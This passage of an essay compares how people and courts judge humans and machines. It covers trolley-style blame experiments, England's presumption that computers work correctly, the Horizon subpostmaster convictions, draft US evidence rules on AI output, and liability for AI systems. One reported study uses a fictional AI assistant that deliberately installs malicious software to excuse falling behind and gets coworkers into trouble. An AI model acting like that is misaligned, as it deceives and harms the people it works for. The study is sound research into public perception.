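Another line of research began with a moral dilemma about a train that has lost its brakes and is carrying four miners towards a wall. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can save them by switching the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner who can't hear it coming. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, put this dilemma to 316 people in two experiments. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants thought it was more permissible for the robot than for the repairman to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed the repairman considerably more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice.

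Hidalgo and colleagues think their rule explains this, since one death is a better outcome than four, but later figures make that doubtful. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz showed 633 people an illustrated version of the story and asked them to assign blame on a sliding scale. With neutral wording, the repairman got 47.9 points for switching the train and 27.8 for doing nothing. A mechanical-looking robot got 24.0 for switching it and 31.4 for doing nothing. If participants had judged the robot only by outcome, they should have blamed it far more for four deaths than for one, but they blamed it only about seven points more. Most of the contrast between the human and the robot comes from the extra blame the repairman got for deciding to kill somebody.

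The robot's appearance seemed to matter. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, participants blamed it more for switching the train than for doing nothing, just as they did with the human, although the text was the same for both robots. Malle and Scheutz conclude that people hold only mechanical-looking robots to a different standard. However, the results for the two robots did not differ significantly when compared directly. Participants also showed the human pattern towards a stationary AI system with no body, which is odd if looking like a machine makes the difference. The researchers suspect that people had no clear idea what an "AI" was and fell back on their general sense of right and wrong.

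Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study in which people thought a humanoid robot's decisions were less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. This result and the earlier one can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies measured different things. People could blame a humanoid robot more for acting than for doing nothing, as they do with humans, and still find both of its choices a little worse than the same choices by a human.

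Attempts to repeat the original result have been mixed. In Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, with 941 people, participants blamed both the mechanical robot and the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing. In their third, saving the four miners meant dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. Participants who read only text gave the human 53.0 points of blame for acting and 22.3 for doing nothing, but gave the robot 26.4 either way. The pattern was similar with pictures, but in both cases it would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant effect in the same direction.

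*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) offers stronger support, finding that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots relatively more than they blamed humans for failing to intervene. The share of people who refused to judge a robot morally at all differed between the countries, at 16.3% in the paper's first Japanese experiment and about 32% in earlier American ones.

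Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people excuse the repairman for hesitating to kill someone because they can easily imagine being in his place, which they find hard to do for a robot. An earlier study by Malle and Scheutz fits this explanation better than the outcome rule. In that study, a human pilot or an autonomous drone must either launch a strike that could kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that the human got far more blame for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the machines got about the same for both. People applied the same norms to the pilot and the machines, but the researchers think people accepted different justifications for each.

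In other dilemmas, people do not want machines to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about a rescue after an accident. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. Participants seem to have thought that one choice was right and expected the robot to make it, while allowing the lifeguard some discretion. This fits the computational standard quite well, if "the right output" can mean more than a low number of deaths.

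Doubts about competence may also explain some of the differences. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* notes that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, yet accept both human and robot nurses disobeying orders to protect a patient's autonomy. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) studied passive euthanasia, in which doctors let a patient die by stopping or withholding treatment. Participants preferred human doctors to AI partly because they believed the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. People who believe this could apply the same standard to humans and machines and still object more to the machine.

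### Why some studies find equal blame

Kneer and Christen list studies in which people judge machines more leniently than humans, and others in which people judge machines equally or more harshly. They conclude that much depends on the context. We can be more specific about some of the reasons why the results differ.

People's judgments depend a good deal on what a story says about the agent's mind. In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, an agent's knowledge affected blame for a robot about as much as for a human. By Hidalgo and colleagues' formula, knowledge should have mattered less for the robot. But the robot could "take his own decisions", so it probably seemed to have a lot of agency. Zhang and colleagues would then expect people to judge it much like a person.

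People can also blame a human and a machine equally because they judge both by the outcome. This probably happened in Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's bail study, which gave participants little other information about the human.

How people judge drivers and driverless cars depends partly on whether somebody made a mistake. In Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, the drivers were unlucky, and participants excused them more readily than they excused driverless cars. In Awad and colleagues' scenarios, the drivers made clear errors, which gave participants a reason to blame the humans as well.

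Researchers also get different results depending on whether they ask about the act or the agent. The pattern of wrongness judgments did not differ significantly between the human and the mechanical robot in any of Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, even when the pattern of blame judgments did. In the first experiment, about 17% of participants explicitly refused to call an artificial agent's decision morally wrong or right, while 35.5% refused to treat it as a target of blame. Many of those who rejected it as a target of blame set the blame scale to zero. Suppose a third of participants do this and the rest give the robot 45 points, the same as they would give a human. The robot's average would then be 30, which would make it look as if everyone had been a little lenient.

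Small changes in wording can have large effects too. When Malle and Scheutz wrote that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", instead of switching it onto the side track, people no longer judged the human and the robot differently. Perhaps thinking about the victim made it harder to see the robot's decision as a calculation. We probably can't use an effect that depends on one phrase to predict how people would react to a real accident, which they would hear about from many sources in different words.

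### Judging every AI by one

People may also draw different conclusions from a single act depending on whether a person or a machine did it. Manoli and colleagues, however, found that one act of sabotage by an office assistant made people think worse of the assistant's whole group, by about as much for humans as for chatbots. They told about 720 Americans about an assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers get into trouble. In the other, it installs ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

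In a second study, the assistant was called Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs or humans in general. The table shows how immoral the participants expected each to be.

| | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Ezal's sabotage made participants think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but barely changed what they thought of humanity when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Participants also know many humans, so they learn little from one more bad one, but they may have little else to go on when they judge AIs.

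Generalising from one machine is sometimes reasonable, because copies of a program usually share its faults. If one copy of the accountant's screening program misreads applications, the others probably do too, whereas one recruiter's mistake is much weaker evidence about other recruiters. In this sense, generalising is part of the computational standard, since someone who finds a defect in a product expects to find it in other units. But different companies' systems can be as different as a satnav and a chatbot, and a fault in one is then poor evidence about the rest.

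The table also shows that people judged AIs less harshly in some respects. Ezal's sabotage was explicitly deliberate, and participants expected the human Ezal to behave worse than the AI Ezal. In the first study, the average after the sabotage was also higher for the human assistant (5.30) than for the chatbot (4.53), although the paper's text describes the increase as larger for the chatbot. This difference between humans and AIs is roughly what Hidalgo and colleagues' rule would predict for deliberate harm, though participants were predicting future conduct rather than judging wrongness. Even after reading about an AI that sabotaged its own office, participants expected AIs in general to behave less immorally than humans.

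These 2025 studies used invented assistants and patients, so they do not show how people judge a system they use every day. Current chatbots can plan, remember earlier conversations and give reasons for their actions, which may make them seem to have more agency than the algorithms in Hidalgo and colleagues' stories. If so, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that people should be more willing to excuse a chatbot's accidents. Researchers could test this by replacing the algorithm in the tsunami story with a chatbot that some participants already use, and comparing regular chatbot users with people who have hardly tried one.

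## Different standards of proof for people and for computers

In most of these experiments, participants learned from a story what had happened, for example that a car had swerved or that an algorithm never selected Hispanic candidates. They accepted this and judged how wrong it was. In a real dispute, somebody has to establish the facts first. The rejected accountant may insist that she has ten years of experience while the screening program's record shows none, and a court would have to decide whether to believe her or the record.

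Judging an act is different from deciding what to believe about it. A juror can be certain that stealing from a post office is wrong and have no idea whether the defendant did it. Courts have rules for deciding what to believe. The burden of proof determines which side must prove a fact, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly they must prove it. A presumption is something the court takes to be true until there is evidence against it. The best-known presumption is that the accused is innocent.

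The law of England and Wales also presumes that computers were working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence when a computer's figures are the main evidence against someone. Under the computational standard, we judge a machine by whether it worked correctly, but in practice courts presume that it did before anyone has checked.

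### From section 69 to the presumption

Until 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales treated computers with more suspicion. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), anyone using a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think that misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

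In 1997, the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section missed the main source of mistakes, because most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from someone entering wrong data. It also thought that computers were becoming too complicated for parties to vouch for, and that a person who had only received a printout might know nothing about the computer that produced it.

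Parliament followed this advice in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the change took effect the next year. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that judges had developed in earlier cases about mechanical instruments, such as the speedometer in a police car.

In principle, the presumption that software was working correctly is fairly weak. As the Ministry of Justice explains it, the accused doesn't have to prove that the software failed. Once there is evidence that it may not have been working correctly, the side relying on it has to prove that it was.

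The presumption makes sense for a speedometer, which does one simple thing and is easy for a mechanic to test. A large accounting system can handle millions of transactions correctly and get a few wrong while still appearing to work. Such errors are neither obvious nor caused by typing mistakes, so the Law Commission's main argument doesn't cover them.

Even a system that is nearly always right can be a poor basis for an accusation. Suppose that 10,000 branches of a business balance their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 balances a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000, it produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft creates a real shortfall in one balance out of 5,000, it produces 24 real ones. The software is right about 99.99% of the time, yet it caused a third of the shortfalls that investigators will look into. Prosecutors pick the balances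 that look wrong, which are the ones most likely to contain a software error.

### How it worked against subpostmasters

Subpostmasters run local post office branches in Britain. From about 1999, they had to keep their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock it should have. When a branch had less than this, the Post Office often demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Hundreds were wrongly convicted because faults in Horizon had made the evidence false.

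Suppose that Horizon calculates that a branch should have £31,000 in cash, and the subpostmaster counts £25,000. The case against her could develop like this:

1. The prosecution presents Horizon's figures, which show that £6,000 is missing. It doesn't have to begin by showing that Horizon was working.
2. The subpostmaster says that she took nothing and that the system must be wrong. The court wants evidence of a fault, and her word that the figure is wrong doesn't identify one.
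3. To find a fault, she needs the system's transaction logs, its error reports and a list of its known bugs. The Post Office and Fujitsu have these, and she does not.
4. She asks for them. The other side replies that they contain nothing relevant, or that her request is too vague because she can't say which fault she is looking for.
5. Since nobody has shown a fault, Horizon's figure stands. The money must then have gone somewhere, and she was in charge of it.

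The subpostmaster needs the records to identify a fault, but she can't get them until she names one. Critics of the presumption make the same point in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, saying that evidence to rebut it is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the computer system. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, also concludes that subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption and so could not prove their innocence.

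Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* uses the cases of Seema Misra and Lee Castleton to show how hard it can be to prove that a computer was not working. Misra went to prison for theft in 2010. The Post Office sued Castleton in a civil court, where he represented himself and lost. The subpostmasters only began to win when they sued together. According to Computer Weekly, 555 of them took the Post Office to the High Court in 2018 in a case about Horizon's reliability. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls. Each defendant had supposedly needed to show this alone, but it took a group of that size, with lawyers and technical experts, to establish it.

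These cases resemble the accidents Elish describes, in which the nearest human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. But the pilots and plant operators in her examples were present at a failure that everyone could see. Nobody in court could see Horizon's failure, so the subpostmasters took the blame for thefts that had never happened. Once a court accepted the shortfall as real, it could conscientiously apply the juridical standard, asking what the subpostmaster knew and intended, and still convict an innocent person.

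The presumption's own contribution is harder to judge. Post Office Scandal reports no known civil or criminal case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Lawyers rarely cite a rule that nobody is contesting, so the courts may have relied on it without saying so. Or judges, jurors and defence lawyers may have trusted computers regardless of the rule, in which case abolishing it would remove only part of the problem.

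### Withheld records

In January 2025 the British government announced that it would look again at the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blamed the wrongful convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", not on the presumption itself. Prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material that might undermine their case. If the Post Office had done so, the subpostmasters could have challenged Horizon effectively. The ministry added that no change to the presumption would protect people from a party that misleads the court, which is already a crime.

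The Court of Appeal's reasoning supports the ministry here. The court quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly and to disclose what it knew.

Critics reply that disclosure is least dependable in these cases. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, says that courts often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute, and that the defence needs more money to challenge a prosecutor's assertion that a system is reliable. A duty to disclose relevant material does little to help a defendant who has to explain why the material is relevant before she can see it.

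The two explanations are compatible, because the presumption affects what happens when disclosure fails. Missing records weaken the prosecution's case if it has to show that the software worked, but they weaken the defence if the court presumes that it did. The presumption therefore reduces the risk for a prosecutor who would rather not look into a system's faults.

Section 69 was no guarantee either. In February 2026, Lord Beamish, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), on a website that republishes parliamentary debates, records his account of her finally receiving a letter that overturned her conviction. Beamish has also taken up the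 cases of people convicted on evidence from Capture, the program that some branches used before Horizon. There are probably fewer than 30 of these cases, and most must also date from before the repeal. We don't know whether anyone in these trials tried to apply section 69, and defendants who plead guilty rarely test the evidence. An organisation may also certify its own software in good faith, or even when it doesn't believe in it.

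### The call for evidence and what followed

In its call for evidence, which ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025, the ministry asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. In her foreword, the justice minister Sarah Sackman summed up the existing rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice warned that if Parliament brought section 69 back unchanged, the section might cover text messages and social media posts as well as a bank's accounting software. The ministry therefore proposed to change the rule only for evidence that software generates. This would include evidence from accounting programs such as Horizon and from software that detects fraud or plagiarism, as well as automatic reports based on what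 hospital staff enter into handheld devices. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports on the contents of mobile phones.

Some of these examples seem to be misclassified. A breathalyser calculates a number from a measurement of a person's breath rather than recording one that already exists, so a fault in its software can lead to a sober driver being convicted. The ministry probably had practical reasons for leaving it out. Driving cases are very numerous and often involve computer evidence, and the ministry worried that having to prove that every device worked would slow the courts down. That concern is reasonable, but it is no reason to think that breathalysers are more reliable than accounting programs.

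PROBabLE Futures went further in its response to the call. It wanted prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of showing that a system was reliable, and prosecutors to recognise that a system's errors can be important evidence of innocence. The second proposal would matter most for software that deals in probabilities, such as face recognition, which can work exactly as designed and still identify the wrong person. A rule that required only proof that the software was operating properly would miss that mistake.

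In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, tried to bring back section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that a lone defendant can't take on a corporation or look inside its black box, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE had briefed Parliament on the amendment, and argues in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the growth of AI and deepfakes makes it more important. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, argued that evidence from a computer is hearsay, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026). Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it states. Courts are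 wary of it because nobody can question the person who made it, just as nobody can question Horizon.

Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment and returned in March with a more flexible one. It would have abolished the presumption and left it to rules of court to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. By then, ministers and peers had discussed keeping the presumption and changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. The peers who had pressed for reform thanked the minister for working with them but had reservations about this plan. One said that it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix", Parallel Parliament reports. She also asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to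 the system.

Procedural rules could help with that by requiring prosecutors to say early on which software they rely on and what they know about its faults. But the rules probably can't change what a court must assume. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, agreed that they could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, and said this remained a matter for the common law. The minutes concern experts, not computers, but the presumption is also part of the common law, so the same limit would presumably apply.

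As of December 2026, the presumption still appears to be in force. The call for evidence closed more than a year and a half ago and has not so far led to a law that replaces the presumption. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", without saying what that would be.

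### An American rule for AI evidence

American rulemakers have started from nearly the opposite assumption. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. A party who wants an expert to testify must show that the expert's opinion will probably help the jury, that it rests on enough facts, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI system to reach the opinion, the court can examine that too.

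A party might avoid this scrutiny by leaving out the expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, gives the example of face recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to prevent this. Machine output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person would have to meet the standard for expert testimony.

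The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A few people told the committee there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

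The committee then rewrote the rule. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. In a note to the rule, the committee advises judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the other side had access to it, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the result. It also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine", which is almost the reverse of the English presumption.

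Every one of those checks would have helped the subpostmasters, but Rule 707 probably wouldn't have applied to their cases. The rule is meant for systems whose output resembles an opinion, and it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon mostly added up transactions, which is work for a bookkeeper rather than an expert witness, and it did its damage through output that looked like plain fact.

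The same committee has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which divides the burden of proof differently. Someone who claims that generative AI fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The following table compares the four rules.

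| Rule | Who must show something first | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, England and Wales, until 2000 | The party using the evidence | The computer was working properly, or its faults did not affect the document |
| Present presumption, England and Wales | The party challenging the evidence | The software may not have been working correctly |
| Draft Rule 707, United States | The party using the evidence | The AI system's output is probably the result of reliable methods, reliably applied |
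| Draft Rule 901(c), United States | The party challenging the evidence | There is enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item |

The deepfake draft and the English presumption both require the challenger to produce evidence first, but this requirement is fairer to someone challenging a deepfake. A man who appears in a fake video may be able to prove that he was somewhere else that day. A subpostmaster whose branch shows a false shortfall has no comparable evidence, because everything that could explain the shortfall is inside the computer system.

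Neither American draft is in force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 for now and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa also reports a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

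Even if the committee adopts Rule 707, a judge's decision to admit AI evidence would not establish that the evidence is correct. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee shares this worry because, under its draft, an expert might persuade the judge to admit the evidence before the trial and never appear in front of the jury.

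### When machines must explain more than people

Courts may trust a computer's output too readily, but in other settings people hold computers to a higher standard than they hold each other. European data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The accountant could invoke it against a screening program that rejected her without human involvement. If a recruiter had read her application and rejected her himself, that provision would not entitle her to an account of how he thinks.

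Rule 707 would create a milder version of this difference. In its note, the committee says that if nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, a court should usually find that the system's methods have not been shown to be reliable. The committee points out that human experts who rely on experience must also explain how that experience led them to their conclusion. But such an expert only has to give her reasons, not explain how her brain produced them.

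In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The paper reviews evidence that human decision-making is often opaque, even to the person deciding. A recruiter may sincerely say that he rejected an accountant for lack of experience when it was really because of her accent. Juries in English criminal trials don't give reasons for their verdicts.

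In their own proposal, Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. We can explain a chess computer's move by the electrical currents in its circuits (the physical stance), by how its program works (the design stance), or by saying that it wanted to protect its queen (the intentional stance). People normally justify their actions in the third way, by citing beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form, which they think is usually better than describing a system's internal workings.

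For the screening program, this would mean telling the accountant that it rejected her because it recorded no relevant experience, and that it would have accepted her with five years. She could then reply that she has ten. A list of the program's millions of numerical settings would be more complete but would not help her. The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

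Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that in two kinds of situations, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They think this has consequences for automated transport in particular.

Explaining a self-driving car's behavior in terms of beliefs and goals can leave out information that engineers need. Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and the manufacturer explains that the car believed the road was clear and wanted to reach its destination. This could be a fair description of what happened, and we might expect no more from a human driver. But an engineer couldn't learn from it why the car failed to detect the cyclist, or whether every other car running the same software will fail in the same way. To find out, she would have to examine the design.

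People also know roughly how other people make mistakes. If a driver says that the sun was in his eyes, we can imagine this and judge whether he should have slowed down. A machine may fail for reasons that no human would guess, such as a sticker on a road sign, so its users can't fill the gaps in a short explanation from their own experience. This is a reason to ask for more detail about a machine's decisions, even if human decisions are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues say.

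Engineers can take a program apart, run it again on the same data and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a recruiter. It isn't obviously unfair to ask for more information where more is available, as long as it is useful and doesn't cost too much to produce. Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this, since they object to demands that go beyond what is necessary or helpful.

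Horizon is a good test of the disagreement, because its output was easy to explain in the form that they prefer. The system reported that £6,000 was missing because the recorded transactions added up to £6,000 more than the cash in the branch. That explanation was clear and accurate, but a subpostmaster could not use it to dispute the shortfall. She needed to know whether the recorded transactions had taken place, and she could find that out only from the logs, the error reports and the list of known bugs. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore have the better case when someone disputes whether a system worked. But if the accountant accepts that the program read her file correctly and wants to know what counted against her, she needs grounds she can contest, and there is little reason to demand more from the program than from the recruiter.

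## Whether the law should hold people and machines to different standards

In the United States, someone who sues another person over an accident usually has to show that the person was careless, while someone who sues over a product often has to show only that it was defective. People in experiments judge humans and machines in a similar way, but that doesn't justify the legal difference. A law that merely copied people's reactions might leave victims without compensation or keep safer machines off the road.

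### Carelessness and defects

Most accidents fall under the law of negligence. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, explains that a person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her a loss that a court can compensate. Reasonable care is the care a hypothetical reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. In 1947, an American court suggested one way to work this out, which was to compare the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Under this test, skipping the precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

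In 1963, the Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers of defective products could be liable even if they had not been careless. Other states soon adopted this rule, known as strict liability.

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist, whose injuries cost her $100,000. In one version, a person is driving; in another, the van drives itself and doesn't detect her because of a hidden crack in its camera. One camera in 100,000 has such a crack, and each cracked camera causes an accident like this one, so the expected loss is $1 per camera. A scan that would find the cracks costs $20 per camera, so a manufacturer that doesn't buy it isn't careless.

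| Who was driving | What went wrong | What the cyclist gets |
|---|---|---|
| A person | He was reading a message | $100,000 from the driver |
| A person | He looked carefully, but low sun hid her | Nothing |
| Software | The camera had a crack that reasonable checks miss | $100,000 from the manufacturer |
| Software | Nothing, because she swerved out too late for any vehicle to stop | Nothing |

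In the second and third cases, everyone took reasonable care, but only the manufacturer has to pay. Strict liability moves the loss from the cyclist to the manufacturer, which can add about a dollar to the price of each van. It doesn't give the manufacturer a reason to buy the scan, since paying for the accidents is cheaper than buying it.

The difference is smaller when the dispute is over a product's design. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the designer took reasonable care. When software drives a car badly, the cause is more likely its design or training than a cracked part, so the manufacturer may face a standard similar to negligence.

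Negligence also fits the juridical standard only partly. A driver who didn't know that wet leaves are slippery still has to drive as a reasonable person would. Courts consider some excuses, such as low sun in his eyes, but his good intentions don't excuse him.

### The argument for two standards

The case for judging people and machines differently goes roughly like this:

1. A court can find someone guilty only by considering what was in that person's mind.
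2. The law does not recognise a mind in a machine.
3. People still need compensation when a machine harms them.
4. Courts should therefore judge a machine by how it performed, and make people answer for it.

Liability for serious crimes and some civil wrongs depends on the defendant's state of mind. In American law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. But a court can hold someone liable for negligence without deciding what he was thinking. An argument based on state of mind therefore gives no reason to treat a careless driver and a badly performing self-driving van differently.

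Some legal scholars would avoid the second premise by making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Making it a legal person would do little for the cyclist unless it also had money or an insurer.

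Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, challenge the premise in a different way. They cite experiments in which AI agents pursued goals persistently and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not make the system a person or give it rights. If they are right, courts could sometimes apply rules about intention to machines without deciding whether machines have minds. Much of the conclusion would still hold, because people would still have to pay the damages.

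The third premise concerns the legal version of the responsibility gap. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives the example of MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. In 2024, it told owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, so it may be hard to find anyone who deserves moral blame for a particular one. But a court doesn't need to find such a person to make the city pay, since strict liability exists partly for cases in which nobody was at fault.

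The law can therefore hold someone liable for a harm even when nobody is morally to blame. But nobody will be liable if the law requires fault and either nobody was at fault or the victim can't prove who was.

The premises also don't establish which people should answer for a machine, or how strictly. A government could compensate victims from a fund and sue nobody. The stronger argument for making manufacturers pay is that businesses are often in the best position to prevent injuries and can spread the cost through insurance, as Abbott says of product liability in general. This argument has little to do with minds, and it also applies to a haulage company with 5,000 human drivers, so it may support strict liability for large businesses whether they use people or machines.

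### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who teach law at Yale, accept that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. They worry that a company could therefore use a program to escape liability wherever the law requires proof of intention. They propose that courts treat an AI program as an agent that acts for people and creates risks but has no intentions. The people it acts for would have to reduce those risks to a reasonable level.

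The law already has two ways of dealing with intentions that are missing or hard to prove, and Ayres and Balkin would use both. A court can ascribe an intention, for instance by presuming that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intentions and compare conduct with an external standard, as it does in negligence cases.

One proposal would apply the same rule to AI as to humans where the law requires reasonable care or imposes strict liability. A firm that replaces its financial advisers with a program would owe its clients the same very high standard of care as before. But where a human is liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the proposal would require the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to act reasonably. Replacing a person with a program would therefore never lower the standard, and would sometimes raise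 it.

Defamation shows how this would work. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes, and it invents several. On this view, a court should treat the chatbot like a product that may have a defective design, because it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot was reckless about the truth. The court would consider whether the developer chose training material carefully, tested the system and filtered harmful output. A user who publishes the list can be liable too, since she decided to publish it and should know that chatbots invent things.

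They defend the stricter rule by arguing that the law's reason for being lenient towards people doesn't apply to chatbots. People who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet even when what they want to say is true, so courts protect them by requiring proof of a guilty mind. A chatbot has no freedom to protect and isn't afraid of being sued.

A company that could be liable for careless design whenever its chatbot says something false about a politician might stop the chatbot from discussing politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a human who defames someone with actual malice just because other people want to listen. But the lenient rule for human speakers also benefits listeners, who would lose that benefit when they got their information from a chatbot. Liability for careless design seems easier to defend for programs that drive or give financial advice, because people who do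 those jobs must already take reasonable care.

### Judging the machine as a driver

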